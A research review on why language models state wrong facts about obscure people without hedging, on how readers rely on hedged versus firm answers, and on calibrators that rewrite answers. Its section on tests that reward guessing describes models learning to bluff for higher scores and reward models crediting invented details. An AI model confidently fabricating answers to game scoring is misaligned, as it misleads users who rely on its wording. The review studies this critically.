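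Some of the paper's numbers are inconsistent. It reports 38, 63 and 23 confident errors in different places for the same base model, LLaMA-3.1-8B. Its main results show accuracy falling after further training, but its breakdown by dataset shows accuracy rising. The size of the effect is therefore uncertain, although the number of confident errors rises in every comparison between a base model and its final version.

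The paper's published counts suggest that the chat format of the prompt explains more of the rise in confident errors than the paper claims. The paper attributes most of the rise to changes in the models themselves. For LLaMA-3-8B, however, the base model made 18 confident errors, while the further-trained version made 637 with the chat format and 108 without it, so the format accounts for about 85% of the increase. The same calculation gives about 66% for Qwen3-8B and 49% for Mistral-7B. Further training still increased confident errors without the chat format, but by less than the headline figures suggest.

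The prompts asked only for a name, so the study can't show whether further training makes models drop hedges. But it does suggest why some errors would be hard to hedge. When the researchers took ten more samples for each confident error, the model repeated the same wrong name every time for 68.4% of the errors. In these cases, its answers show no sign of doubt that a hedge could express.

Telling LLaMA-3-8B to write "I do not know" unless it was completely confident didn't help much either. In one test by Huang and colleagues, the instruction removed 5.6% of the model's confident errors, but the model kept only 65.2% of its correct answers.

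### Learning to guess from training examples

*Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (Kang, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) gives a more specific account of what fine-tuning teaches. Suppose a training example asks where Sokolović was born and gives "Sarajevo" as the answer. If the model already has some knowledge of him, the example strengthens a link between the question and the answer. If it has none, it can still improve its predictions by learning what answers to such questions generally look like, which in this case means naming a city in the usual style.

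Kang and colleagues call this a "blind guess". It is the one distribution of responses that fits all the unfamiliar training examples best, whatever the question:

blind guess = the distribution P that minimizes the total training loss over the unfamiliar examples

They hypothesize that a model falls back on this guess when it later meets an unfamiliar question. They tested this on Llama 2 7B, using multiple-choice questions with options A to D. When the correct answers in the training examples were spread evenly over the four letters, the model's predictions for unfamiliar questions became evenly spread too. When the answers to the unfamiliar training examples were always B or C, its predictions drifted towards an even split between B and C.

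They then fine-tuned the model on TriviaQA questions in three ways. They measured how unfamiliar a question was by how often the original model got it wrong in 12 attempts.

| Answers in the training examples | What the model did as questions became less familiar |
|---|---|
| The correct answer to every question | Gave more wrong answers |
| "I don't know" for unfamiliar questions | Said "I don't know" more often |
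| The same number of "I don't know" answers, placed at random | Said "I don't know" at about the same rate |

The third version shows that examples of "I don't know" work only when they are attached to questions the model can't answer. Misplaced examples could explain why Vicuna's "unsure" answers weren't concentrated on obscure entities, though nobody has shown that they do.

The same idea would explain firm answers about obscure people. If a dataset always gives a correct, unhedged answer, even to questions the model can't answer, the model learns to guess in the same style when it sees an unfamiliar name. This might also explain some of the popular substitutes, since a city that is often the right answer for other basketball players would be a sensible guess for a player the model doesn't recognise.

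Reward models can also guess when they score unfamiliar answers. Kang and colleagues trained reward models to judge whether answers were correct. When all the unfamiliar training examples were correct, the reward model learned to give unfamiliar answers high scores. In RLHF, such a model could reward invented details about an obscure person because it cannot recognise them as false.

These experiments give better causal evidence than the studies of popularity because Kang and colleagues changed only the training examples and kept everything else the same. But they used a small model and trained it to abstain rather than hedge. They also counted a question as unfamiliar if the original model tended to get it wrong, which can happen with a difficult question about a famous subject.

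### Tests that reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests of language models encourage guessing. Most give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability *p* of being correct scores *p* points on average, while an abstention scores none. Guessing is therefore always worthwhile, however small the chance of being right.

Kalai and colleagues compare two imaginary models. Model A signals its uncertainty correctly and never makes anything up. Model B knows the same things but always guesses when it is unsure. Model B scores higher on these tests, so developers who try to improve their results would tend to produce something closer to Model B. Kalai and colleagues think this is why made-up answers survive later training that is often meant to reduce them.

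Kang and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B with a reward of +2 for a correct answer and −3 for a wrong one. When abstaining also scored −3, the model guessed more often as the questions became less familiar. When abstaining scored 0, it abstained more often instead. With abstaining at 0, guessing earns more on average only if the guess has more than a 60% chance of being right, since 2*p* − 3(1 − *p*) is positive only when *p* is above 0.6.

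The argument applies particularly well to rare entities, because those are the subjects on which models most often have to either guess or abstain. However, it explains only why models guess rather than abstain, not why they state their guesses firmly, since a hedge doesn't change the mark on tests like PopQA.

*Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* describes a March 2025 test in which the Columbia Journalism Review gave chatbots excerpts from news articles and asked for details such as the headline, date and publisher. ChatGPT was wrong 67% of the time and never declined to answer, as we would expect from a system that had learned to guess. But the scoring of accuracy tests doesn't explain why it hedged only 7.5% of its responses. More likely causes are reward models that penalize hedges and training examples that contain none.

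## How do readers treat hedged and unhedged answers?

Readers usually accept a flat statement, almost as often as they accept one with a booster. Hedges make them more likely to check or reject an answer, which helps most when the hedged answers are wrong and the reader has a better source. This evidence is about hedging in general, and none of the studies reported here compares readers' reactions to answers about obscure subjects with their reactions to answers about famous ones.

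**Reliance** means acting on an answer without checking it. It differs from trust, which is an attitude, so someone who says they distrust a chatbot may still copy its answer. Researchers call relying on a wrong answer overreliance and rejecting a right one underreliance.

### From "maybe" to "I'm certain"

In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou and colleagues asked 25 people in the United States to imagine a trivia game with an AI agent called Marvin. Each person saw 106 questions about capital cities, such as "What is the capital of Palau?", along with the opening words of Marvin's reply but not the city it named. They chose whether to rely on Marvin or look the answer up later. The researchers picked the capitals that players of an online trivia site find hardest, so that participants would have to judge each reply by its wording.

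Participants relied on 89% of the replies with boosters, 86% of the flat statements and 10% of the replies with hedges. These are the results for some of the phrases:

| Opening words | Share of participants who relied on the reply |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "Maybe it's" | 16% |
| "It is probable it's" | 24% |
| "I think it's" | 44% |
| "I believe it's" | 64% |
| "It is likely it's" | 68% |
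| "I am sure it's" | 84% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |
| "I know it's" | 100% |

Average reliance on hedged answers is low because most of the hedges tested were strong, such as "I'm not sure, maybe it's". Mild hedges reduced reliance much less, and most participants still relied on answers that used "I believe it's".

Small differences in the table mean little, because each participant accounts for four percentage points. The published list includes "I am not confident, maybe it's" twice, at 0% and 8%, and "I'm not confident, maybe it's" at 20%. But the gap between "I'm not sure, maybe it's" and "I am certain it's" is far too large to be due to chance.

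The percentages also don't show how probable a phrase made an answer sound. Even if everyone took "I think it's" to mean a 60% chance, some people would rely on the answer and others would want better odds. Participants in this experiment only had to say they would look an answer up, which took no effort. People who have to do the search may rely on hedged answers more often.

### When the wording misleads

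Zhou and colleagues then turned the task into a scored game and recruited 25 new people for each of three versions. Participants now saw Marvin's full answer and got feedback after each of 50 rounds. They gained a point for relying on a right answer, lost a point for relying on a wrong one, and scored zero for looking the answer up. Half of Marvin's answers were wrong, so a player who always relied on it would finish with a score of zero.

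In the first version, Marvin used boosters only for right answers and hedges only for wrong ones. In the other two versions, it broke this rule five times in the first 20 rounds and followed it in the remaining 30.

| Marvin's wording | Good decisions in the early rounds | Good decisions in the later rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Always accurate | 97% over the whole game | 97% over the whole game |
| Five early wrong answers with boosters | 76% | 86% |
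| Five early right answers with hedges | 66% | 98% |

The 76% does not indicate poor judgement, because a player who went only by the wording would have chosen correctly in 15 of the first 20 rounds (75%). About two thirds of the early answers with boosters were right, so relying on all of them would still have earned points.

In the later rounds, after the wording became accurate, participants who had seen needless hedges recovered completely, but those who had seen errors stated firmly still made worse decisions. The researchers dropped the lowest-scoring fifth of participants, so these figures probably overstate how well the average participant did.

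The paper also reports that participants who saw firmly stated errors became more willing to rely on hedged answers, at 9% compared with 3% in the experiment without scores. But elsewhere it gives about 10% for the experiment without scores, so the increase may not be real.

Feedback allowed players to learn how far to believe Marvin. But someone who asks a chatbot where Sokolović was born will often never find out whether the answer was right. We therefore expect readers to learn only slowly that a model's unhedged statements about obscure actors are unreliable, though these experiments didn't test this.

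### "I'm not sure" and "It's not clear"

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, tested whether it matters who seems to be uncertain. They gave 404 people in the United States eight yes-or-no medical questions, which they could research however they liked. Three of the four groups also saw answers attributed to a fictional AI search engine. The answers came from Microsoft's Copilot, with links to sources, and the researchers chose them so that four were right and four were wrong.

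One group saw the answers without hedges. The second group saw half the answers open with a first-person hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me that". The third group saw half open with an impersonal hedge, such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". The researchers assigned the hedges at random, so a hedge did not indicate whether an answer was wrong.

| | No hedges | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges | No AI answers |
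|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 104 | 92 | 94 | 114 |
| Final answer matched the AI's | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
| Final answer was correct | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |
| Correct when the AI was right | 88.5% | 90.2% | 88.7% | 77.9% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 33.0% | 47.8% | 40.1% | 64.7% |

First-person hedges, such as "I'm not sure", significantly reduced agreement with the AI and increased accuracy. Impersonal hedges, such as "It's not clear", had smaller effects in the same direction, which could be due to chance. This is weak evidence that first-person hedges work better, because the two hedged groups didn't differ significantly on either measure. They did differ in how willing people were to use the system again, which averaged 2.91 out of 5 with first-person hedges, 3.36 with impersonal ones and 3.25 without hedges.

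A further breakdown suggests the two kinds of hedge work differently. When the AI gave a wrong answer without a hedge, 43.6% of final answers in the first-person group were correct, compared with 32.8% in the impersonal group and 33.0% in the group that saw no hedges. Reading "I'm not sure" on some answers seems to have made people warier of the rest. An impersonal hedge mainly affected the answer it was attached to: accuracy rose from 32.8% to 48.0% when the AI was wrong, and fell from 94.8% to 83.1% when it was right. Kim and colleagues didn't plan this breakdown in advance, so it needs confirming.

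Hedges placed at random made people more accurate, probably because participants' own web searches were more reliable than the AI. Those without AI answers searched the web for 93% of the questions and did best overall, while those who saw answers without hedges reported searching for only 19%. Seeing a hedge led some people to search the web. If the AI had been more reliable than their searches, the same hedges could have made them less accurate.

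People's reports of checking sources may also be unreliable. Participants who saw AI answers opened a link for about a third of the questions, but for about two thirds they said they had based their answer on reading the linked sources. Some had apparently read only the titles.

### Longer answers and the reader's confidence

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, compared readers' confidence in an answer with the model's. They showed 301 people answers with explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o, and each person rated how likely 40 answers were to be correct. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, and the small GPT-4o answered trivia questions.

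In the first experiment, 122 people read explanations in the models' usual style. These readers' ratings barely separated right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.59 to 0.60. The models' own probabilities did much better, at 0.75 to 0.78. The probabilities therefore contained information about which answers were doubtful that the explanations left out.

Readers also generally overestimated the models' accuracy. The choice of questions may partly explain this. Steyvers and colleagues selected them to cover the full range of model confidence, and the models got only 50% to 63% right. Readers used to easier questions would expect the models to do better.

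In the second experiment, 179 people read explanations that varied in wording and length. Each explanation included the words "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", regardless of the model's actual confidence. For the trivia questions, the long explanations had a median of 95 words and the short ones 24. The shortest explanations gave only the answer and the expression of confidence, in about nine words.

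Readers' confidence rose with each step from "not sure" to "sure", and also with the length of the explanation. The difference in confidence between long and short explanations had a Bayes factor of 25, meaning the data were 25 times more likely if length mattered than if it didn't. But the extra text didn't help people spot errors, with an AUROC of 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for no explanation.

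This could be a problem in biographies of obscure people, where a model may write many sentences based on little information. The length might make the account seem better informed and offset the effect of an "I think" in the text. Steyvers and colleagues tested explanations of single answers, so their results can't confirm this for biographies.

The researchers then estimated what would happen if a model's wording matched its confidence. They kept only the ratings of answers where the two agreed, such as an answer that said "I am not sure" and had a low probability from the model. In this subset, readers were better at judging how accurate the answers were and at telling right answers from wrong ones.

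However, their own answers to the multiple-choice questions didn't improve. Across the multiple-choice experiments, participants gave the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answer would have been right 39% of the time. Readers can learn from a hedge that an answer is doubtful, but not which answer is better. The medical participants could search for a better answer, whereas these readers had only the explanation and what they already knew.

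### The same phrase in different settings

In *REL-A.I*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) used the trivia game to test whether readers react to a phrase the same way in every context. They ran three experiments with 50 people each. As in the first Marvin experiment, participants saw only the opening words of the answers.

One experiment compared two agents that used the same expressions of confidence, except that one began half its replies with a greeting. Greetings raised reliance by an average of 1.7%, and "I'm happy to help!" raised it by 2.9%. Reliance also differed by 30% between people who saw the greeting agent as more competent and those who saw it as less competent, but this is a correlation between two reactions to the same agent, not an effect of adding a greeting.

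Another experiment compared two agents that both used 20 moderately confident phrases, such as "I believe it's". One agent also gave 10 replies with boosters, such as "I'm certain it's", and the other gave 10 with strong hedges, such as "It could be". Participants relied on the moderate phrases significantly less when they came from the agent that used boosters, where they sounded weaker by comparison.

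If this contrast carries over to ordinary chats, a single "I think" from a model that rarely hedges would be a stronger warning than the same words from one that hedges often. In the medical experiment, first-person hedges seemed to make people warier of unhedged answers as well, which hints at an effect in the other direction. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because one concerns mild hedges and the other flat statements. Either way, a score for a phrase alone can't fully predict how readers will treat it.

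People also relied about 10% more on answers to questions that involved calculation than on other answers, even when the expressed confidence was the same. The questions covered subjects such as accounting, law, psychology and medicine, but the experiment didn't compare well-known topics with obscure ones.

All the phrases in these experiments were English. Zhou and colleagues note in *Relying on the Unreliable* that people use hedges and boosters very differently across languages and cultures. The figures for "I think" or "I'm not sure" may therefore not hold for their translations.

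### Hedges on the wrong answers

Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, compared well-placed hedges with badly placed ones. They used recordings of a puzzle in which a person describes a piece and GPT-4.1 has to find it among 24 similar ones. The person can't see what the model picks, so they have to judge its choice from its message, much as someone asking about an obscure actor has to judge an answer they can't directly check.

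The researchers showed these recordings to 210 people in the United Kingdom, in five groups of about 42. Participants judged whether the model had chosen the right piece and said whether they would accept the move. Every group saw the same moves, and the model had got about 36% of them right.

| What participants saw | Accepted right moves | Accepted wrong moves |
|---|---|---|
| The model's original message | 79.0% | 78.3% |
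| The message and a description of the chosen piece | 78.6% | 57.1% |
| The same, with hedges only on wrong moves | 73.7% | 36.4% |
| The same, with hedges where the model was uncertain | 60.1% | 50.2% |
| The original message and a view of the board | 64.8% | 30.1% |

With only the original message, people accepted right and wrong moves equally often. A precise description let them compare the chosen piece with the one requested, and hedges on wrong moves helped further. The researchers used the correct solutions to place these hedges on about half of the wrong moves. Adding the hedges lowered acceptance of those moves from 59% with the description alone to 34%.

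No real system could place hedges this way, because it would need the right answer in advance. For the fourth group, the researchers instead added a hedge whenever the model's own estimates were spread over many pieces. Acceptance of hedged wrong moves fell from 57% to 41%, a difference that could be due to chance. Acceptance of mistakenly hedged right moves fell from 87% to 49%. Overall, these participants were no better at telling right moves from wrong ones than people who saw the description without hedges.

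The fourth group's hedges were close to random. Of the 42 moves the system flagged, 29 (69%) were wrong, compared with about 64% of all moves in the study. The model's stated confidence on these moves had an AUROC of 0.5, which is chance level. The result shows only that hedges based on a very poor signal don't help, so a model might still be able to place its own hedges well.

People may be more likely to accept an error that a system fails to flag if it has hedged elsewhere in the conversation. When the system failed to flag a wrong move, 62% of participants accepted it, compared with 56% when there were no hedges in the conversation. The researchers report this difference without testing it. Plausibly, once people have seen a model hedge, they take an unhedged message as a sign of confidence.

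Poelitz and colleagues measured what people said they would do with a recorded move, not how they behaved in a live game. The uncertainty was also about which puzzle piece someone meant, rather than about a fact. The same reasoning applies to factual answers, though, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose that a model gives 100 answers, of which 50 are right, and that readers rely on 86% of flat statements and 10% of hedged answers, as they did with Marvin:

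| Where the hedges go | Right answers relied on | Wrong answers relied on |
|---|---|---|
| No hedges | 43 | 43 |
| On 50 answers chosen at random | 24 | 24 |
| On the 50 wrong answers | 43 | 5 |

When hedges are random, readers avoid relying on 19 wrong answers but also on 19 right ones, so half of the answers they do rely on are still wrong. If the hedges fall only on the wrong answers, that share drops to about 10%. Random hedges can still be worthwhile when an error would do serious harm or when readers have a good way to check the answer, as they did with the medical questions.

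### When readers know little about the subject

Marvin's questions were about places most participants knew little about, but an entity can be obscure to readers without being rare in training text. Few people can name the capital of Palau, yet it appears in every list of the world's capitals. Zhou and colleagues also set Marvin's errors themselves, so the experiment doesn't measure how often a model is wrong about such places. They used only difficult capitals, with no easy ones for comparison.

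Steyvers and colleagues came closest to testing the effect of readers' own knowledge. They asked participants how well they would do on each academic subject without help, and compared those who expected to get more than half the questions right with the rest. For GPT-3.5's answers, the first group had an AUROC of 0.600 and the second 0.579, a difference that could easily be chance. Their calibration errors were almost identical, at 0.289 and 0.292. However, people's ratings of their own knowledge are a poor substitute for a test of it, and someone who knows some physics may still not know the answer to a particular physics question.

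An entity's obscurity may affect how much hedging matters to readers, although none of the experiments tested this. Many readers would notice the mistake in "Dante was born in Naples", so the lack of a hedge would not harm them. A reader who asks about Sokolović can judge "He was born in Mostar" only by its wording. The answer is also harder to check when few pages mention him and a search may bring up someone with a similar name. However, readers may expect a chatbot to struggle with little-known people and check those answers more often without being prompted.

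If readers react to wording in the same way for both kinds of subject, we can estimate the consequences. Take again a model that is right about famous people 90% of the time and about obscure people 20% of the time, and that hedges at the rates Sadi and colleagues found on complete questions. Suppose again that readers rely on 86% of flat statements and 10% of hedged answers. For every 100 answers of each kind:

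| | Famous people | Obscure people |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers relied on | 72 | 16 |
| Wrong answers relied on | 7 | 55 |
| Share of relied-on answers that are wrong | 9% | 78% |

Hedges would reduce the number of wrong answers about obscure people that readers rely on from 69 to 55. About 53 of those 55 would be unhedged, so readers would still rely on them even if they ignored every hedged answer.

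## Can a separate calibrator correct a model's wording?

A separate calibrator can bring a model's wording closer to its accuracy, but it tends to hedge many right answers along with the wrong ones. In the systems that researchers have tested, one part estimates the chance that an answer is correct, and another rewrites the answer to suit that estimate. The three studies below are about hedging in general. Some of their examples are about little-known people, but no study compares obscure subjects with famous ones.

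Suppose a model writes "Zijah Sokolović was born in Mostar", and the first part estimates a 30% chance that this is right. The second part might change the sentence to "I'm not sure, but he may have been born in Mostar." The city is still wrong, but the reader now has a reason to check it. Training the answering model to hedge would make this second step unnecessary.

The two-part design is promising because models often have information about their errors that their wording leaves out, as Steyvers and colleagues found.

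### Adding a calibrator to BlenderBot

Mielke, Szlam and colleagues coined the term "linguistic calibration" in *Reducing conversational agents' overconfidence through linguistic calibration* (2020, published in a journal in 2022). They worked with BlenderBot, a 2.7-billion-parameter Facebook chatbot trained mostly on Reddit conversations. It was very weak by current standards and answered only 4.8% of their TriviaQA test questions correctly. Its settings required replies of at least 20 tokens, so it couldn't just say "I don't know".

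People labelled the chatbot's answers as right or wrong and sorted them by wording into four groups: confident, doubtful, admitting ignorance and off-topic. The confident group included flat statements, so it roughly corresponds to unhedged answers. All three raters chose the same group for only 44% of the answers in one sample, but at least two agreed on 98%. Replies like "I'm not sure, but I do know that…" were hard to classify.

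The researchers built the system in four steps:

1. They trained a calibrator, a small network that reads BlenderBot's internal representations of a question and its answer and returns the probability that the answer is right. It learned from 50,000 TriviaQA questions, with answers that software had marked by looking for an accepted answer in the text.
2. They fine-tuned BlenderBot to follow control tokens, which are markers in the input that set the level of confidence. The training examples came from 25,000 of the questions, and each marker matched the wording of BlenderBot's original answer. The resulting model could change its tone on request, but it often changed the answer too.
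3. They fine-tuned it again to keep the answer fixed. The input now included BlenderBot's original answer and a second marker, which indicated whether the new answer should have the same content or different content.
4. They chose a cut-off of 0.375. If the calibrator's estimate was higher, the system asked for a confident answer, and otherwise it asked for a doubtful one.

When the researchers requested confident wording for questions that BlenderBot had originally answered correctly, 88% of the new answers were still correct after both rounds of fine-tuning, compared with 57% after the first round alone.

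Rewriting probably changed the content of wrong answers more often than that of right ones. The "same content" examples included only pairs in which both answers were right, so the model was never trained to preserve a wrong answer. In one of the paper's examples, BlenderBot described a frogmouth as a freshwater amphisbaenian (a kind of burrowing reptile). The rewritten answer was "I'm not sure, but I think it's a type of freshwater fish." A frogmouth is a bird, so the hedge was appropriate, but the rewriting replaced one error with another.

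### The cost of more reliable statements

The calibrator raised the share of confident answers that were right from 13.7% to 38.9% by leaving very few confident answers. The totals in the table come from the paper, and the numbers of right and wrong answers were calculated from its percentages.

| | Original BlenderBot | With the calibrator |
|---|---|---|
| All answers | 3,793 | 3,793 |
| Confident answers | 1,062 | 72 |
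| Confident and right | about 145 | about 28 |
| Confident and wrong | about 917 | about 44 |

The system removed about 95% of the confident errors, but also about 81% of the confident right answers. Overall accuracy barely changed, at 5.1%, but about 165 of the system's roughly 193 right answers no longer sounded confident.

Measured by AUROC, the new system's wording was a worse guide to whether an answer was right. If answers are classed only as confident or not confident, the published figures give an AUROC of about 0.77 for the original chatbot and 0.57 for the new system. The original gave few right answers, but most of them were confident, whereas most of the new system's right answers sounded like its wrong ones. The comparison somewhat favors the original, because nearly 1,300 of its replies admitted ignorance or were off-topic, and these count as wrong answers given without confidence.

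The choice of cut-off explains much of this result. Mielke and colleagues chose the value that made confident answers right as often as possible, and did not penalize hedging a right answer. A lower cut-off, or several levels of hedging, would have kept more of the calibrator's information. Even so, a chatbot that is right 5% of the time should hedge nearly everything, though a better model might be able to keep more of its firm answers.

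### How much does the question alone reveal?

The researchers also trained a version of the calibrator that used BlenderBot's representation of the question but not of the answer. They report that it predicted correctness almost as reliably as the full version, which suggests that a system could decide whether to hedge before it generates an answer.

The strength of this result depends on the measure. The question-only version had an expected calibration error of 0.006, lower than the full calibrator's 0.018. But a calibrator that gave every answer a 5% chance of being correct would also have an error close to 0, without distinguishing correct answers from incorrect ones.

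Another measure in the paper, average negative log-likelihood, does depend on how well the calibrator tells correct answers from incorrect ones. It is the average of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability the calibrator gave to the actual outcome, so lower is better. The full calibrator scored 0.165 and the question-only version 0.180. Giving every answer a 4.8% chance of being correct would score about 0.193, so the question alone provided roughly half of the full calibrator's improvement over a constant guess.

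BERT, a separate language model that reads only words, scored 0.164 after fine-tuning, so a calibrator may not need access to the answering model's internals. BERT could have learned which kinds of question BlenderBot was more likely to get wrong, such as those beginning with "Who" or "Which".

The calibrator gave only 28 test answers a better than even chance of being right. They concern subjects such as Las Vegas, Spider-Man and *Game of Thrones*, which hints that its estimates reflected how famous the subject was, although the researchers didn't measure popularity. Answers about famous subjects could still be wrong, and one of the 28 placed Pearl Harbor in Pennsylvania.

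### Matching hedges to a corrected score

Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, published in May 2026, choose from a whole range of hedges instead of two levels of confidence. They leave the answering model unchanged and process each answer in five steps:

1. The model answers the question 20 times. Another model groups the answers by meaning, and the system keeps one answer from the largest group.
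2. The system gives that answer a confidence score. The best results came from using the share of the 20 answers in the largest group, which is close to intrinsic confidence.
3. A formula corrects the score, based on how often answers with similar scores were right on other questions.
4. The system looks up the five hedges that best match the corrected score. They come from a prepared list that records how sure each phrase sounds and how much readers' interpretations vary.
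5. A language model rewrites the answer using those hedges as a guide.

The correction in the third step is called Platt scaling:

corrected score = σ(*w* × ln(*s* ÷ (1 − *s*)) + *b*)

Here *s* is the original score, and σ(*x*) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*x*)) turns the result back into a number between 0 and 1. The researchers fit *w* and *b* to questions with known answers. Suppose *w* is 0.5 and *b* is −0.7. If 18 of the 20 answers agree, the original score is 0.9, and the formula lowers it to 0.6. The rewriter would then hedge with a phrase like "I think" instead of stating the answer flatly.

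The researchers tested five open models on academic multiple-choice questions (MMLU), questions about a supplied passage (SQuAD 2.0) and questions that invite common misconceptions (TruthfulQA). They used 30% of each set to fit the correction and the rest for testing. These are the averages for the method based on agreement between answers:

| | MMLU | SQuAD 2.0 | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduction in calibration error | 50% | 59% | 45% |
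| AUROC of the original wording | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| AUROC when asked to hedge | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.63 |
| AUROC after rewriting | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.66 |

Calibration improved much more than discrimination. Platt scaling can make every answer sound less sure, which helps an overconfident model, but it normally keeps the answers in the same order of confidence. The rewritten wording can therefore separate right answers from wrong ones only about as well as the original scores, which had an AUROC of about 0.65 on each set.

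The improvement may also look larger than it would to human readers. The three small language models that scored the hedges for the list also scored the rewritten answers, so the test partly measures whether their scores are consistent with their own earlier ones. Their scores had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the human ratings collected by Tao and colleagues, but their instructions included reference values from that same research.

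Some results got worse on the paper's second measure, which estimates how surprised readers would be to learn whether an answer was right. Yeh and colleagues call this "faithfulness", although it compares wording with correctness rather than with intrinsic confidence. For GPT-OSS-20B on MMLU, the surprise score rose from 0.58 to 1.33 when the rewriting relied on token probabilities, although calibration error fell slightly. The score fell to 0.56 when the rewriting relied on agreement between answers.

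### Does the correction work on other questions?

A correction fitted to one set of questions also helped on the others, but sometimes much less. The table shows the average reduction in calibration error when the signal is again agreement between answers.

| Questions used to fit the correction | Tested on SQuAD 2.0 | Tested on TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 31% | 34% |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 59% | 50% |
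| TruthfulQA | 57% | 45% |

The table leaves out tests on MMLU because the published figures conflict. One reported reduction in error is as large as the starting error given elsewhere in the paper.

Yeh and colleagues found that a correction carried over best when the models were overconfident by a similar amount on both sets. This could be a problem for rare entities. Suppose that when 18 of 20 answers agree, the answer is right 90% of the time for famous people and 30% of the time for obscure ones. A correction fitted to an equal mix of the two would score all these answers at about 0.6. Answers about famous people would then sound too doubtful and those about obscure people too sure, even if calibration looked perfect on average.

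Fitting a separate correction for each level of entity popularity might solve this, but the study didn't test it. Its questions were also poorly suited to studying rare entities, since SQuAD supplies the relevant passage and TruthfulQA tests common misconceptions.

### Less specific answers instead of hedges

People who are unsure of a fact may give a vaguer answer that they are more confident in, instead of hedging. For example, they may say "Sokolović was born in Bosnia" without naming a city. This answer is true whether he was born in Sarajevo or Mostar. It works much like an approximator such as "around 1950".

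Jiang, Liu and Van Durme (2025), in *Conformal Linguistic Calibration*, make a model's answers vaguer in this way. They treat abstention as the extreme case, because "I don't know" is compatible with every possible answer. Their method has five steps:

1. A small Llama 3 model answers the same question 100 times.
2. GPT-4o lists the distinct answers, and the system counts how often each one occurs.
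3. Starting with the most common answer, the system adds similar ones to form larger and larger sets. If the most common date for Brexit is 2020, for instance, it adds 2019 before 2016, even if 2016 came up more often.
4. For each set, GPT-4o writes a claim that covers the answers in the set but not the others. For the largest city in the United States, a set containing Los Angeles and New York but not Chicago might become "a coastal city".
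5. Questions with known answers determine how large the sets must be to keep errors below a chosen limit.

The last step uses conformal methods, statistical techniques that set error limits from a sample of known cases. The guarantee has the form:

P(error rate ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − α

Here ε is the highest acceptable error rate, and α is the accepted risk of exceeding it. The limit applies to the average over questions like those in the sample, not to each answer. The error rate for obscure people could therefore be well above the limit if the rate for famous people were well below it.

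One of the paper's examples is the birthplace of Pepi Litman. The model's most common answer was Kyiv, which was wrong. The first rewrite, "a major cultural and historical center in central or eastern Ukraine", was also wrong. The next one dropped "central or eastern", which made it correct but not much use to someone who wanted to know the city.

On SimpleQA, vaguer answers let the small Llama model exceed GPT-4o's accuracy of 38.2%, but the two models were scored differently. GPT-4o had to give specific answers, while Llama got credit for any relevant generalization. Under the marking instructions, "Somebody wrote it" would count as a correct answer to who wrote *The Great Gatsby*. Jiang and colleagues measured informativeness separately and found that it fell steadily as accuracy rose.

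Making an answer vaguer can't always make it correct if the model knows too little. On SimpleQA, the strictest error limit that Jiang and colleagues tested still allowed 55% of the answers to be wrong. A vague claim summarizes the model's 100 attempts at an answer, so it can be wrong if none of them came close to the truth.

Jiang and colleagues also compared vaguer answers with abstention, using the same 100 samples to measure confidence. On SimpleQA, vaguer answers were considerably more accurate than the answers left after the model abstained where it was least confident. This test has the same bias towards vagueness, because an empty generalization counts as correct and an abstention doesn't.

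### An obscure person's birth date

Because the full method is expensive, the researchers trained a small Llama model to imitate it. This rewriter receives a claim and a required level of confidence and makes the claim vaguer in one step. Jiang and colleagues give the following results for a little-known person and a famous event:

| Required confidence | Miguel Díaz | The United States |
|---|---|---|
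| Original claim | Born on May 8, 1994 | Founded on July 4, 1776 |
| "Would guess" | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| "Somewhat confident" | "born in the year 1994" | Unchanged |
| "Confident" | "born on a day that is not a typical or common birthdate" | Unchanged |

The middle version is the most useful because it keeps the year and drops the day and month, which are harder to know. The last version gives almost no information and is an odd way to express doubt. "I don't know his exact date of birth" would be clearer. The paper doesn't give Díaz's actual birth date, so the example shows how the wording changes but not whether the change was right.

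Other examples are less sensible. The rewriter changed "Tim Whitnall was born on May 12, 1954" to "born on the 12th of a month in 1954", which drops the month but keeps the day. At the "confident" level, it wrote that "there is no available information" about his birth date. A reader could take this as a fact about the public record, but the rewriter had no evidence for it.

Prompting an untrained model to be less specific worked worse. The model often replaced names with "someone" or "something", regardless of the confidence level specified in the prompt.

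### Cost, content and new subjects

All three methods add work to each answer, and they change different things:

| | Extra work for each answer | What changes | Tests on other kinds of question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mielke and colleagues | One estimate and one rewrite | The wording, and sometimes the answer | None beyond TriviaQA |
| Yeh and colleagues | 20 answers, grouping and a rewrite | Mainly the hedges | Improved calibration across three sets |
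| Jiang and colleagues, full method | 100 answers and several GPT-4o requests | How specific the answer is | Needs a new sample to set the limit |
| Jiang and colleagues, trained rewriter | One rewrite for each claim | How specific the answer is | Improved accuracy in biographies |

Of the methods that estimate confidence for each answer, the BlenderBot system needs the least computation, but its developers had to fine-tune the chatbot to build it. The methods based on repeated answers can work with a model whose internals are private, and they may need fewer samples than the researchers used. Jiang and colleagues found an average of 8.7 distinct answers in 20 attempts and 24.5 in 100, and concluded that 20 attempts were enough for the method to work, though with less fine control.

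Comparing a model's repeated answers can't reveal an error that it makes every time, and most of the confident errors that Huang and colleagues found were of this kind. A correction can lower the score of all consistent answers by the same amount, but it can't single out the wrong ones. If 100 answers are identical and wrong, there are no alternatives for a vaguer claim to cover, so the claim may stay just as specific.

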